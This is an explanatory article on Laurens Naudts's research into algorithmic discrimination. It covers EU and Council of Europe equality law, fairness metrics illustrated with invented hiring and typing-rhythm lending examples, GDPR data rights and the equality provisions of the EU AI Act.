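# Laurens Naudts on AI, equality law and the EU AI Act

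## Naudts's career and the European law he works on

Laurens Naudts is a Belgian legal scholar who studies how algorithmic differentiation affects equality. Algorithmic differentiation is the use of computers to classify, rank or score people so that a public body or company can treat them differently. Employment agencies do this to jobseekers, welfare offices to people on benefits, and online platforms to nearly all their users.

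Naudts joined the Centre for IT & IP Law at KU Leuven in Belgium in August 2014, according to *Laurens Naudts* on researchportal.be, a register of researchers. His doctoral project there ran from December 2017 to January 2023 and ended in a thesis on equality and automated decisions, *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?* From July to September 2020 he was a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin.

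He then moved to the University of Amsterdam as a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Information Law (IViR) and the AI, Media and Democracy Lab. The university runs the lab with the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and the research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica (CWI), according to CWI's *AI, Media & Democracy*. In July 2026 IViR still listed him among its research and teaching staff, though without a job title. He has stayed affiliated with Leuven as a senior researcher.

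Outside the university, Naudts has advisory roles with the Council of Europe and Algorithm Audit. The University of Amsterdam's *L.P.A. (Laurens) Naudts* lists both organisations but does not describe the work. The Council of Europe is the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and is separate from the EU. Algorithm Audit is a non-profit that convenes independent commissions to advise on particular algorithms.

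### How a machine-learning system sorts people

Some automated systems apply rules that a person wrote, such as "reject anyone without a driving licence". A machine-learning system derives its rule from examples in past data. It looks for correlations, meaning features that tend to occur together, and uses them to predict something about a new person or to score and rank people. Both kinds of system can discriminate, as Xenidis (2025) stresses in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a study for the Council of Europe, but it is harder to see how a machine-learning system does so.

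In an invented example, an employer has files on 1,000 past applicants, 500 women and 500 men, to use as training data. The employer must choose a target, which is what the system will try to predict. It would like to predict who will do the job well, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. So it settles for predicting whether the recruiters hired the person, which the files do record. The recruiters hired 150 of the men (30%) and 50 of the women (10%). The example assumes that prejudice alone caused this gap.

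The employer deletes the column for sex, but the files still show career gaps, which 200 of the women and 50 of the men have. Suppose the recruiters ignored gaps and hired 10% of women and 30% of men, whether or not they had one. Then they hired 35 of the 250 people with a gap (20 women and 15 men), or 14%, and 165 of the other 750, or 22%. A program searching for correlations will find this one and give new applicants a score of 14 if they have a gap and 22 if they don't.

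If the employer now interviews only people who score above 20, and the new applicants resemble the old ones, 40% of the women and 10% of the men will be excluded. No recruiter held a career gap against anyone. The gap is a proxy for sex, meaning a piece of data that stands in for it because the two are correlated. The program reproduces much of the old prejudice by relying on the gap, even though the files no longer mention sex.

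Real systems may use far more variables, and their proxies can be much less obvious. In *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Arien Voogt from Algorithm Audit*, the organization's staff told the European AI Fund that it has advised against sorting people by ZIP code or type of SIM card in certain risk-profiling systems. Both serve as proxies for ethnicity, though few people would guess that SIM card type does.

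Xenidis attributes this as much to developers' choices, including the target, the predictors and the threshold, as to bad data. The invented employer made at least two such choices, the target and the threshold. If it had been able to predict performance at work, the recruiters' prejudice might have mattered much less, though performance ratings can also reflect prejudice. If it had interviewed everyone who scored above 10, the same skewed scores would have excluded nobody.

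The problem also occurs in real systems. Austria's public employment agency developed a prototype, known as the AMS algorithm, that predicted jobseekers' prospects to help case workers decide who should get support. Researchers found in 2020 that it discriminated against single mothers and people with a migration background, among others. Xenidis also describes systems that predict benefit fraud, in which the idea of a "risky" claimant reflects old stereotypes about people in poverty. The fraud example matters legally because poverty does not fit easily into equality law.

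### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU discrimination law began with the Treaty of Rome of 1957, which required equal pay for men and women. The motive was largely commercial, because only France had such a law at the time and employers in the other founding states would otherwise have had cheaper labour. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, trace how legislators and the Court of Justice of the EU expanded this rule into a general body of equality law. Most of that law is now in four directives, which are EU laws that each member state must write into its own legal system. The directives set a minimum, so a state may protect people further.

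The law forbids unequal treatment, such as an employer preferring one applicant to another, only when it is connected with a protected ground. A protected ground is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. The connection can take two forms.

Direct discrimination means treating one person worse than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. The employer would face this charge if it had left the column for sex in its files and the program had marked women down for being women. The employer's intentions would make no difference, and it usually could not defend itself by showing that the practice was useful, because the law allows only a few narrow exceptions.

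An employer that deletes the column can still discriminate directly. The Court treats some proxies as "inseparably linked" to a protected ground. Pregnancy is the standard example, and treating someone worse because of it is direct discrimination on grounds of sex. A career gap is probably too loose a proxy to count, since fifty of the men had one.

Looser connections can count as indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. The Court of Justice introduced the idea in 1986 in *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, a case about a firm that gave only its full-time workers access to a pension scheme. The scheme did not mention sex, but excluding part-time workers mainly affects women when far more women than men work part-time.

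The rule is then lawful only if the employer can justify it under a proportionality test. The employer must name a legitimate aim and show that the rule is both appropriate and necessary. A rule is appropriate if it actually serves the aim, and necessary if no less harmful means would do as well. In the *Kalliri* case of 2017, the Court applied this test to a Greek rule that applicants to the police academy be at least 1.70 metres tall, which ruled out most women. It accepted that the police have a legitimate interest in officers who are fit for the work, and that some police work demands physical strength. But it doubted that height measures strength, and it pointed out that the academy could test candidates' physical ability instead.

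The employer would probably lose if the same test were applied to the career-gap score. The disadvantage is clear, at 40% against 10%, and the aim of finding suitable staff without reading every application is legitimate. The problem arises at the second step, because the score predicts what prejudiced recruiters used to do, which is a poor guide to who is suitable.

If the employer instead had good performance data showing that people with career gaps really did worse in this particular job, its defence would be much stronger, and the same 40% against 10% might be lawful. So the size of the disparity doesn't settle whether a system discriminates in the legal sense. Engineers may want to know what value of a fairness metric (a statistical condition that a system's outputs must meet to count as fair) would satisfy the law, but Weerts and colleagues warn them that the usual answer is some version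 of "it depends". Researchers at VUB, a university in Brussels, helped to write guidance for Dutch public bodies and companies that takes a similar approach. Under it, organisations are not barred from using postcodes, but they should check how and why a system draws a distinction, and whether the reasons are good ones.

### Fixed and open lists of grounds

All of this presupposes a protected ground, and in the EU directives the list of grounds is fixed. It also changes from one area of life to the next:

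| Area | Grounds that the EU directives protect |
|---|---|
| Employment | Racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
| Goods and services | Racial or ethnic origin, sex |
| Education | Racial or ethnic origin |

These directives therefore don't cover a bank that refuses someone a loan because of their age, though national law may well forbid it. Income and social background are not in the table. If the employer's program had marked down people from poor districts, an applicant would have a claim under the directives only if they could show that this also disadvantaged a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, however arbitrary the score.

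A system might also treat women and older people acceptably on average, yet treat older women badly. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a claimant who cannot prove discrimination on either of two grounds alone cannot establish discrimination on the two combined. Weerts and colleagues read this as a failure to recognise intersectional discrimination, meaning disadvantage that arises from two grounds combined.

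The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, leaves its list of grounds open. Article 14 forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race, colour, language, religion, political or other opinion, national or social origin, association with a national minority, property, birth "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights can therefore accept grounds that nobody had in mind when the Convention was signed in 1950. In *Carson and Others v the United Kingdom* (2010), for instance, it accepted a person's place of residence as an "other status".

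The Convention's openness to new grounds is useful against algorithms, which can sort people by any feature, but a claimant can get a new ground accepted and still lose. The pensioners in *Carson* lived abroad, and the United Kingdom did not raise their state pensions in line with inflation as it did for pensioners at home. They lost because the Court held that the two groups were not in a comparable position. A state can also defend a difference in treatment by giving an objective and reasonable justification, which again involves proportionality.

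Article 14 also has a narrower reach, since it protects people only in matters that touch another Convention right, such as respect for private life or the protection of property. A later protocol removes this limit, but only for the states that have ratified it. People bring Convention claims against states, so an applicant rejected by a private company's software cannot take the company to the Strasbourg court. The directives give that applicant much firmer protection if the ground of discrimination is on their list.

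The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights falls somewhere between the two. Its Article 21 has a long, open list of protected grounds that includes social origin, property and genetic features, and the Court of Justice has in some cases applied it to disputes between private parties. But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so not every unfair score can be challenged under it.

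### The three EU regulations

Three other EU laws matter to Naudts's work, though none is primarily an equality law. All three are regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without needing national legislation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It sets out when an organisation may collect and use such data and gives people rights over data about them.

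The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the development, sale and use of AI systems in the EU, and imposes stricter duties where the risk to safety or fundamental rights is greater. It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A simple program that applies handwritten rules may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it discriminates.

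The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, including social media platforms, marketplaces and search engines. It sets their duties on illegal content and transparency. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society.

A rejected applicant might thus have a claim under equality law and further rights over the data behind the score, but these can be hard to use. In a discrimination case, the claimant has to produce enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination before the other side has to rebut it. Each woman in the invented example would have seen only her own rejection, while the 40% and 10% figures were in the employer's files.

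Real claimants have met the same obstacle. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped to wrongly flag people as fraudsters, and they struggled to learn how and why it had classified them, let alone challenge the result. In France, campaigners filed a freedom of information request about the system that gives families on benefits a risk score. They received source code for former versions and partly redacted lists of variables.

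Better access to evidence would help these people, but it would not settle what a court should do about a pattern that matches no protected ground, or whether the people it disadvantages have been wronged. IViR's *Mr. L.P.A. Naudts* describes research on equality, non-discrimination, privilege, oppression and domination in a digital society. These subjects all concern which differences in treatment are unjust and who may contest them.

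## When sorting people by algorithm is unfair

Lenders and employers have to sort people, because a bank that approved every loan would fail and an employer with one vacancy must turn most applicants away. In his thesis, *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?* (2023), Naudts therefore looks for a way to tell the justifiable inequalities that result from the unjust ones.

By then Naudts had worked on the question for years. In *Fair or Unfair Algorithmic Differentiation?* (2017), he used luck egalitarianism, the view that inequality is unjust when it comes from bad luck rather than people's own choices. In "How Machine Learning Generates Unfair Inequalities", a chapter in *Data Protection and Privacy* (2018), he discussed machine learning, "social reconstruction and the self", then algorithmic inequalities, and looked for collective tools in data protection law. The chapter's title suggests an argument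 he develops in his thesis, that algorithms can create new kinds of injustice as well as pass on old ones.

### Equality in three dimensions

Naudts holds that algorithmic inequalities have a distinctive form and scope. A system can sort people by almost any recorded feature, including their interests, behaviour and preferences. In the invented hiring example, the career gap stood in for sex, which people have long used to divide one another. But a program may also group people by a pattern with no social meaning, such as how they type. These people form an algorithmic aggregate. They need not share any identity and may not know that the group exists, whereas a social group, such as women or an ethnic minority, has a position, history or identity that others recognise.

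Naudts calls the new injustice "non-representational". The term probably covers harm that does not follow the categories by which society already sees and stereotypes people.

Scope matters because one prejudiced bank manager can turn away only the people who come to one branch, whereas a model used by many banks can lead them all to refuse the same people. Naudts argues that such sorting can change society if its scale is large enough.

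Naudts proposes a model of equality with three dimensions for judging these inequalities. The moral dimension is equal concern and respect. The socio-relational dimension is equal standing, which people lack if others treat them as inferiors. The distributive dimension is equal access to the goods that matter for justice, such as income, jobs and opportunities. The dimensions are connected, so someone who loses a job because of a prejudiced score loses income and may also be regarded as a second-class applicant.

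In his thesis, Naudts uses the model to assess European equality law and draws on political philosophy to fill in the model's dimensions. For the socio-relational dimension, he examines theories of oppression and domination. For the distributive dimension, he uses two accounts of which goods matter. One is John Rawls's account of primary goods, such as rights, income and opportunities, which every citizen needs. The other focuses on capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be.

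### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

In *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Naudts and Vedder argue that avoiding arbitrariness is not enough to make sorting fair. They start from the simpler answer many people would give, that sorting is unfair when it is arbitrary. Non-arbitrariness is a procedural standard, which concerns how someone makes a decision, while a substantive standard concerns what the decision should achieve. Borrowing from the scholars Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, Naudts and Vedder go through three possible meanings of "arbitrary".

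"Unfair" could mean unpredictable. A welfare office might fix that by explaining its algorithm well enough for claimants to foresee the result. But if the algorithm disproportionately disadvantages marginalised people, it will still do so when they can foresee the result.

A decision could be unfair because the decision-maker ignored the rules, as when a case worker overrides the computer to favour an unemployed relative. Software is good at avoiding this. Even a neural network, a type of machine-learning system whose workings can be very hard to explain, follows some method unless its designers build in randomness. But a harmful rule is still harmful when a machine applies it without exception.

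It could also mean irrational. In law, this is the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, so anyone who treats two people differently must point to a relevant difference between them. Naudts and Vedder think AI passes this test too easily, because finding relevant differences is often the system's whole purpose. They cite Sandra Wachter, an Oxford scholar, who observes that data science can make almost any attribute appear relevant because it deals mainly in correlations.

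This objection works best against a weak idea of rationality. The Court of Justice applied a stricter one in *Kalliri* when it doubted that height measures strength, and Wachter herself wants decisions to rest on information with a proven or intuitive link to the matter at hand. Naudts and Vedder agree that relevance counts, but they also want to consider the likely disadvantage. They have a point, because past injustice can make a feature a good predictor. If people in a poor district repay less often because they are poor, a lender that marks the district down acts rationally but also makes poverty harder to escape.

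So a decision-maker needs a further standard for deciding which cases are alike. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described justice as having a constant part, "treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for what makes cases alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, all accounts that judge an algorithm by comparing how it assesses different people accept that like cases should be treated alike. Naudts and Vedder hold that the criterion has to come from a moral or political outlook, and theirs is egalitarian.

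They still see a role for procedure. People plan around rules and may legitimately expect officials to apply them consistently, whatever the society's politics. A substantive goal can also shape the procedure. For example, the more an AI system threatens to interfere with people's life choices, the more safeguards they should have for reviewing it.

### Impartiality, Rawls and standing

Naudts and Vedder call it a myth that a decision-maker can stay out of politics by being impartial. They imagine a system that fines every speeding driver, including politicians, and so also fines someone who is rushing to a sick relative in hospital. The example shows only that the rule was crude, because a rule with an exception for emergencies would be just as impartial.

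Their hiring example is stronger. An employer that ignores sex and ethnicity has to select on something else, usually merit, and somebody must define a "good employee". The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that such definitions concern whether a person follows certain social rules or has a temperament the evaluator likes. People also need opportunities to develop talent, and some get far fewer than others. An employer that ignores ethnicity may therefore favour the majority without noticing. On this view, ethnicity can be a relevant criterion when the aim is to redress a historical disadvantage.

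The two turn to Rawls for a substantive standard. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. One of his answers was the difference principle, which holds that once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged.

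Naudts and Vedder suggest that regulators use this principle to compare designs and choose the one most likely to benefit the least advantaged. If one welfare algorithm handles the average claim faster and another makes fewer mistakes about the poorest claimants, the regulator should prefer the second. This stretches Rawls somewhat, because he wrote about the basic structure of a whole society, not single products. They reply that AI now helps to shape that structure through hiring, welfare and the options people see online. That is plausible for a national benefits system, but less so for one shop's credit model.

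Rawls's theory is also distributive, and relational philosophers object to treating all injustice as a matter of who has what. Two citizens may have the same political rights on paper, but if others hold a demeaning stereotype of one of them, the two will not have an equal say. Naudts and Vedder give the example of airport body scanners that are built on the assumption that everyone is either male or female, and so risk treating transgender and non-binary travellers as unrecognisable. Such a traveller may still catch the flight and lose almost nothing in distributive terms.

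They describe the wrong in Young's terms. Misrepresenting people can interfere with their self-development, meaning their ability to learn and use skills and express their experience where others recognise it. It can also interfere with their self-determination, meaning their ability to help decide the conditions of their own actions. It is awkward to describe an insult as a badly distributed good, although a distributive theorist could still try, since Rawls counted the social bases of self-respect among his primary goods. The remedy is usually for people to behave differently, not for someone to distribute more of a good.

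### A lender that scores typing rhythm

Computer scientists have tried to make fairness measurable with fairness metrics. Popular choices include independence, separation and sufficiency, as de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues note in *Fairness in machine learning* (2026), a survey that found no agreed guidelines for choosing among the definitions in use. For a lender and two groups of applicants, the three mean the following:

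- **Independence:** the lender approves the same share of each group.
- **Separation:** among people who would repay, it approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would not.
- **Sufficiency:** people who get the same decision are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.

Naudts and Vedder mention a credit-scoring algorithm that judges applicants' trustworthiness by their keystrokes as they fill in an online form. In an invented example, a lender has 2,000 applicants, half of them women, and 100 women and 100 men have an unusual typing rhythm. In every group, 60% would repay. But only a handful of earlier borrowers typed this way, and several of them happened to default, so the program has learned to give applicants with this rhythm lower scores.

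| | Women | Men | Unusual rhythm | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Approved | 550 (55%) | 550 (55%) | 20 (10%) | 1,080 (60%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 495 of 600 (82.5%) | 495 of 600 (82.5%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 972 of 1,080 (90%) |
| Would repay, among those approved | 495 of 550 (90%) | 495 of 550 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 972 of 1,080 (90%) |

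All three metrics hold perfectly when a regulator compares women with men. The lender can also pass the tests of arbitrariness, at least in their weak form, by announcing the rule in advance, applying it to everybody and pointing to a correlation in its files.

Comparing people by typing rhythm gives a very different result, with 10% of the unusual typists approved and 60% of the others. Even then, the lender could miss the most serious problem. It knows who repaid only among the people it approved, and 90% of them did in both groups. Among the people it refused, 57% of the unusual typists would have repaid, compared with 15% of the others, but the lender can't see this because it never lent them the money.

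The metrics work well enough here, but nobody thought to treat people who share a typing rhythm as a group. Naudts and Vedder trace this oversight to the field's origins in discrimination law, which led designers to check a short list of sensitive attributes, often one at a time. Checking them one at a time can also hide intersectional discrimination. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classification programs made the most errors with darker-skinned women.

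Researchers have partly addressed this problem. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm of the Dutch education agency to test a tool that looks for bias without demographic data. One of them, Jurriaan Parie, works at Algorithm Audit, which Naudts advises. Such a tool might identify the typists as a cluster with an unusually high refusal rate, provided the auditor gives it the keystroke data.

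A formal standard doesn't have to mention protected groups either. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) compare the chances of people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If the ability to repay is what justifies a loan, the typists' 15%, compared with 90%, is plainly unfair.

On the distributive dimension, one of the three, what people lose matters more than a percentage. Being refused a store card is a nuisance, but someone refused a car loan may lose a job. It also matters whether other lenders use the same model, because if they all do, the 102 typists who were refused but would have repaid may not get credit anywhere.

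The socio-relational dimension concerns the position in which the lender puts applicants with an unusual typing rhythm. The lender has decided how a trustworthy person types, and these applicants have no way to respond. Nobody campaigns for them as a group, since they don't know they have anything in common. If their rhythm comes from a tremor or from writing in a second language, the score also adds to a disadvantage that others already impose on them. Naudts and Vedder think harm deserves scrutiny both when a group shares only a typing rhythm and when its members were already disadvantaged, though the protective measures may have to differ.

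The moral dimension is the hardest to define. Equal respect seems to require that the lender give applicants a reason that takes them seriously, which "people who type like you defaulted" hardly does. But every credit score relies on generalisations, including one based on missed payments. Naudts and Vedder list generalising about people among the harms that are unjust whatever the outcome. Taken literally, that would make all credit scoring unjust, so they need a way to distinguish acceptable generalisations from demeaning ones.

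They also complain that a metric covers one system in isolation. OpenAI's contractors in Kenya, for instance, labelled violent and sexual material for little pay so that ChatGPT's users would see less of it. A model's outputs could satisfy any metric and still depend on labour like this. That is true, but it is hardly a defect in the metric, which was not designed to measure working conditions. Kern, in *Fairness, Justice, and Social Inequality in Machine Learning*, argues for separating technical fairness, meaning unbiased predictions, from normative justice. On this view, the mistake is to call a system "fair" without saying which is meant.

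### When the dimensions conflict

Suppose the regulator now orders the lender to fix its model, and the lender offers two remedies. It could let refused typists send in a medical certificate, which would raise the number approved from 20 to 100. Or it could stop collecting keystrokes, but because keystrokes also help it catch fraud, it would then lend more cautiously and approve only 80 of the typists. The certificate does better on the distributive dimension because 20 more typists get loans, but dropping the keystrokes does better on standing and respect because nobody has to tell a bank about an illness to prove that they are trustworthy.

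A list of three dimensions is not enough for the regulator to choose a remedy, and the difference principle doesn't settle the choice either. The typists may be the least advantaged people in the case, but the regulator still has to decide whether they are better off with more loans or with their privacy.

A defender of metrics would say that this is why regulators need numbers. A company can claim to respect its customers whatever it does, but an outsider can check its approval rate, compare it with last year's and fine the company if it misses its target. Numbers also help the people who build systems. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a 65-page Dutch guide that starts with the algorithm's purpose and context and that organisations can use broadly as a checklist. TNO scientist Cor Veenman said the team had looked at how to measure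 bias and ensure effectiveness together, because an unbiased algorithm that produces no results is useless too.

People can use a metric and still be open about the moral choice behind it. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, showed that many metrics are special cases of equality of opportunity, each with its own moral assumptions. Once those assumptions are written down, others can dispute them. The researchers also found that applying a metric where its assumptions don't hold can do devastating harm to the disadvantaged group.

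Metrics also conflict. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A perfect model approves exactly the people who would repay, so separation and sufficiency hold but independence fails. To approve 50 in each group, the lender must refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who will default, so separation and sufficiency fail. Calculation cannot settle which condition matters more. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) asks whether fairness should mean an equal probability of getting some benefit or the least possible harm to the worst-off, which is a question for political philosophy.

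A company can also satisfy a metric without helping anyone. The lender could equalise its approval rates by accepting only 10% of everyone else, in which case 900 people would lose their loans and no typist would gain one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and propose minimum rates instead. If the regulator required the lender to approve at least half of each group, the lender would have to accept 80 more typists but would not have to refuse anyone else. This is close to the difference principle, because what matters is how the worst-off fare, not the size of the gap. Minimum rates are probably the best evidence that a measurable standard can achieve some of what Naudts and Vedder want. But someone would still have to choose the groups and the minimum, and the rates would not reflect the indignity of the medical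 certificate.

Naudts addresses the problem of conflicting values most directly in *Algorithmic Governance*, a blog post from his doctoral years. He accepts that values such as liberty and equality can conflict, and asks policymakers to make their choices public. He considers whether policymakers should settle on a single fairness criterion, which would stop companies from choosing whichever definition suits them. But he prefers a flexible concept that policymakers re-evaluate periodically, because nobody yet knows the long-term effects of automated decisions on society.

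His later work puts more weight on who takes part. Naudts and Vedder want people to be able to contest the metrics and the assumptions behind them. They cite Marijn Sax, who argues that democracies should keep making room for challenges to any apparent consensus. In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) proposes institutions and procedures that let people make their needs heard.

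So he offers the regulator a way of deciding without saying what to decide. In the lender's case, it would mean asking the typists whether they would rather have the certificate or the privacy. This is sensible, and may be the only respectable way to find out, but they might disagree, and somebody would then have to choose for them. Frequent re-evaluation also reduces the predictability that Naudts and Vedder value, because a lender cannot easily build a system around a standard that may soon change. A regulator could limit this problem by fixing a metric for a stated period, publishing the reasons and then reopening the question. Their argument does not rule this out, and they call the technical work on fairness "laudable". They are more worried about who chooses, since the AI Act gives considerable power over the choice to the providers of high-risk systems and to standardisation bodies.

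## What equality law, data protection and the AI Act protect

A regulator can help people with an unusual typing rhythm only if a law covers them. In *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?*, Naudts asks whom the equality law of the EU and the Council of Europe protects, against which inequalities, and how courts review a difference in treatment when equality competes with other values.

A law can fail on any of these. It may cover many groups but protect only their pay, or cover every group but let judges accept almost any justification. Case law and other scholars' work give a fair idea of how the typists would fare against the invented lender.

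### The typists in court

They would probably fail at the first step under the EU directives, because typing rhythm is not a protected ground. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected grounds and the system of non-discrimination law*, mention web browsers and apartment numbers as other features a program might use. The two researchers point out that this kind of sorting can fall outside the law and still be unfair, for instance if it reinforces social inequality.

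The typists could try to show that their rhythm is a proxy for a protected ground. They can't rely on sex, because as many women as men have the rhythm. An applicant with a tremor may have a disability, but the directives cover disability only in employment. The remaining ground is ethnic origin, which applicants could invoke if they type unusually because they are writing in a second language.

The *Jyske Finans* case of 2017 is not encouraging for people who write in a second language. A Danish credit company asked a customer for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, although he was a Danish citizen. According to Privacy-Web's *Algoritmische discriminatie in Europa*, the Court of Justice refused to accept country of birth as a proxy for ethnic origin. The Court also required a disadvantage to people of a particular ethnic origin, but the company's rule affected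 everyone born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries, a group as mixed as people who write in a second language.

Equality law does better on the second question than its origins in equal pay would suggest. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The residents got the same electricity as everybody else, but the Court of Justice took seriously the offence and stigma the practice caused. It also allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to complain, since she suffered the same treatment. So judges can deal with an injury to people's standing, as long as it relates to a protected ground.

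How strictly a court reviews the reasons for a difference in treatment depends partly on the ground. The European Court of Human Rights demands very weighty reasons for a difference based on sex, for example, but usually gives states more room when the ground is a less familiar "other status", especially in economic and social policy. A new group may therefore qualify for protection under an open list of grounds but receive only weak review.

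Under the directives, companies can easily meet the first part of the test, a legitimate aim. In training slides for the Academy of European Law, Zuiderveen Borgesius considers a firm whose prices harm an ethnic group, and expects that a judge would accept profit as such an aim. The dispute would then be about proportionality. The typists can't argue proportionality because they have no protected ground. If they could, they would have a decent case, because the lender could look at income and past repayments instead, much as the Greek police academy could have tested candidates' fitness.

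### Wachter's artificial immutability

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) wants to remove this obstacle. She accepts that groups like the typists differ from those discrimination law traditionally protects, but argues that they deserve protection anyway. Many protected characteristics are immutable, meaning that a person cannot change them, and it seems wrong to deny someone opportunities because of one. She argues that an algorithm can make other characteristics immutable in effect.

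She identifies five sources of this artificial immutability, and the typists illustrate them all. The lender's criterion is opaque, because the lender doesn't disclose it, and vague, because nobody could say how unusual a rhythm has to be. It is also unstable, because the lender may retrain the program next month. Applicants can neither see the group nor choose whether to belong to it. Society has no concept of such a group, so applicants would struggle to describe what had happened to them. A typist doesn't know what to change, whereas someone refused over missed payments can start paying on time.

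Wachter proposes a legal test based on whether people have control over the criteria and can achieve important goals and steer their path in life. She connects this with her earlier work on a "right to reasonable inferences", under which a company would have to justify the conclusions it draws about people from their data.

A test based on control is close to Naudts's concern with self-determination, and would probably be easier for a judge to apply than his three dimensions of equality. But it is imperfect. The law rightly protects people's religion even though they can change it, and an airline may reject a pilot for poor eyesight, which nobody chooses.

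Control can also make a prediction less reliable. If the lender published the ideal typing rhythm, applicants would imitate it, and it would soon lose its predictive value. The lender would then have to stop using keystrokes. That may be the right result for loans, but it would be a worse one for fraud detection. Wachter's interest in important goals would help exclude trivial cases, such as which advert someone sees, although courts would have to decide which goals are important.

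### What people can find out from their data

The GDPR, by contrast, doesn't depend on a protected ground. Keystrokes are personal data, so each applicant has rights over their own.

For more than a decade, Naudts has looked at data protection as a remedy for discrimination. According to the University of Amsterdam, he and Jef Ausloos presented "Erasing Discrimination in Data Mining. Who Would Object?" at a conference in Sheffield in 2015. The title is a play on people's rights to have their data erased and to object to its use.

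The GDPR contains a few of the collective tools that Naudts looked for in his later chapter on machine learning. An organisation must assess how high-risk processing would affect people's rights before starting it, and a non-profit body can complain on behalf of those affected. But the lender would write its own assessment and would not have to publish it, so the typists might never learn whether the lender had considered them.

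*Meaningful Transparency through Data Rights* (Naudts, Dewitte and Ausloos, 2022) examines the rights that people can use themselves. A company must tell people what data it collects about them and why, and give them a copy on request. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions.

Naudts and colleagues hold that these rights give people some control over their data, since nobody can correct or erase data without knowing that it exists. The rights can also limit the power of the companies that hold the data. That power comes less from how much information a company has than from how much usable knowledge it has inferred from it. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the rights in this way. In March 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered both companies to be more open about the data and mechanisms they used to score and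 profile drivers.

In this account, how well the rights work depends on a person's experience and aims, the surrounding law, and the social and technical setting. A typist who is only curious may be happy with a copy of her keystrokes. If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know what the program inferred from them. If she suspects that the program harms a whole group, she also needs other people's data, but the right of access covers only her own. Naudts and colleagues point to research on collective requests, in which many people ask for their data and combine the answers. This works much better for drivers, who know who their colleagues are and may have a union, than for people who don't know that they are a group.

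The Court of Justice has since strengthened these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The Court held that people in this position can demand an understandable account of how their data was used to reach the result. The company must provide more than a bare formula, and explaining how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough. On this approach, the lender might have to tell a typist that she would have got the loan if her typing rhythm had been ordinary.

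The applicant still wouldn't have the loan. The GDPR strictly limits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, and imposes a general duty of fairness, but otherwise offers little guidance on which criteria a lender may use.

Vedder, in an essay of his own, is more sceptical about data protection. He points out that a machine-learning system's input and output data need not be personal, or even about human beings, to affect people in questionable ways. For instance, a lender could give a district a lower rating because of the state of its roads. The GDPR would apply again once the lender scored a named applicant, so this objection is stronger against how companies build models than against how they use them. Vedder also thinks that transparency can help only as a first step, because people who have learned how a system works still have to judge it.

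### The AI Act before anyone complains

People usually exercise data rights individually, after something has gone wrong. The AI Act instead places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them, that apply before anyone complains. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. According to the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny people a loan, so the invented employer and the lender both use high-risk systems.

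Five of the Act's provisions matter most for equality:

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems look for bias in their data and correct it | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 27 | Certain deployers assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50 | Providers and deployers tell people about chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of some older systems |
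| Article 77 | Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documentation | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

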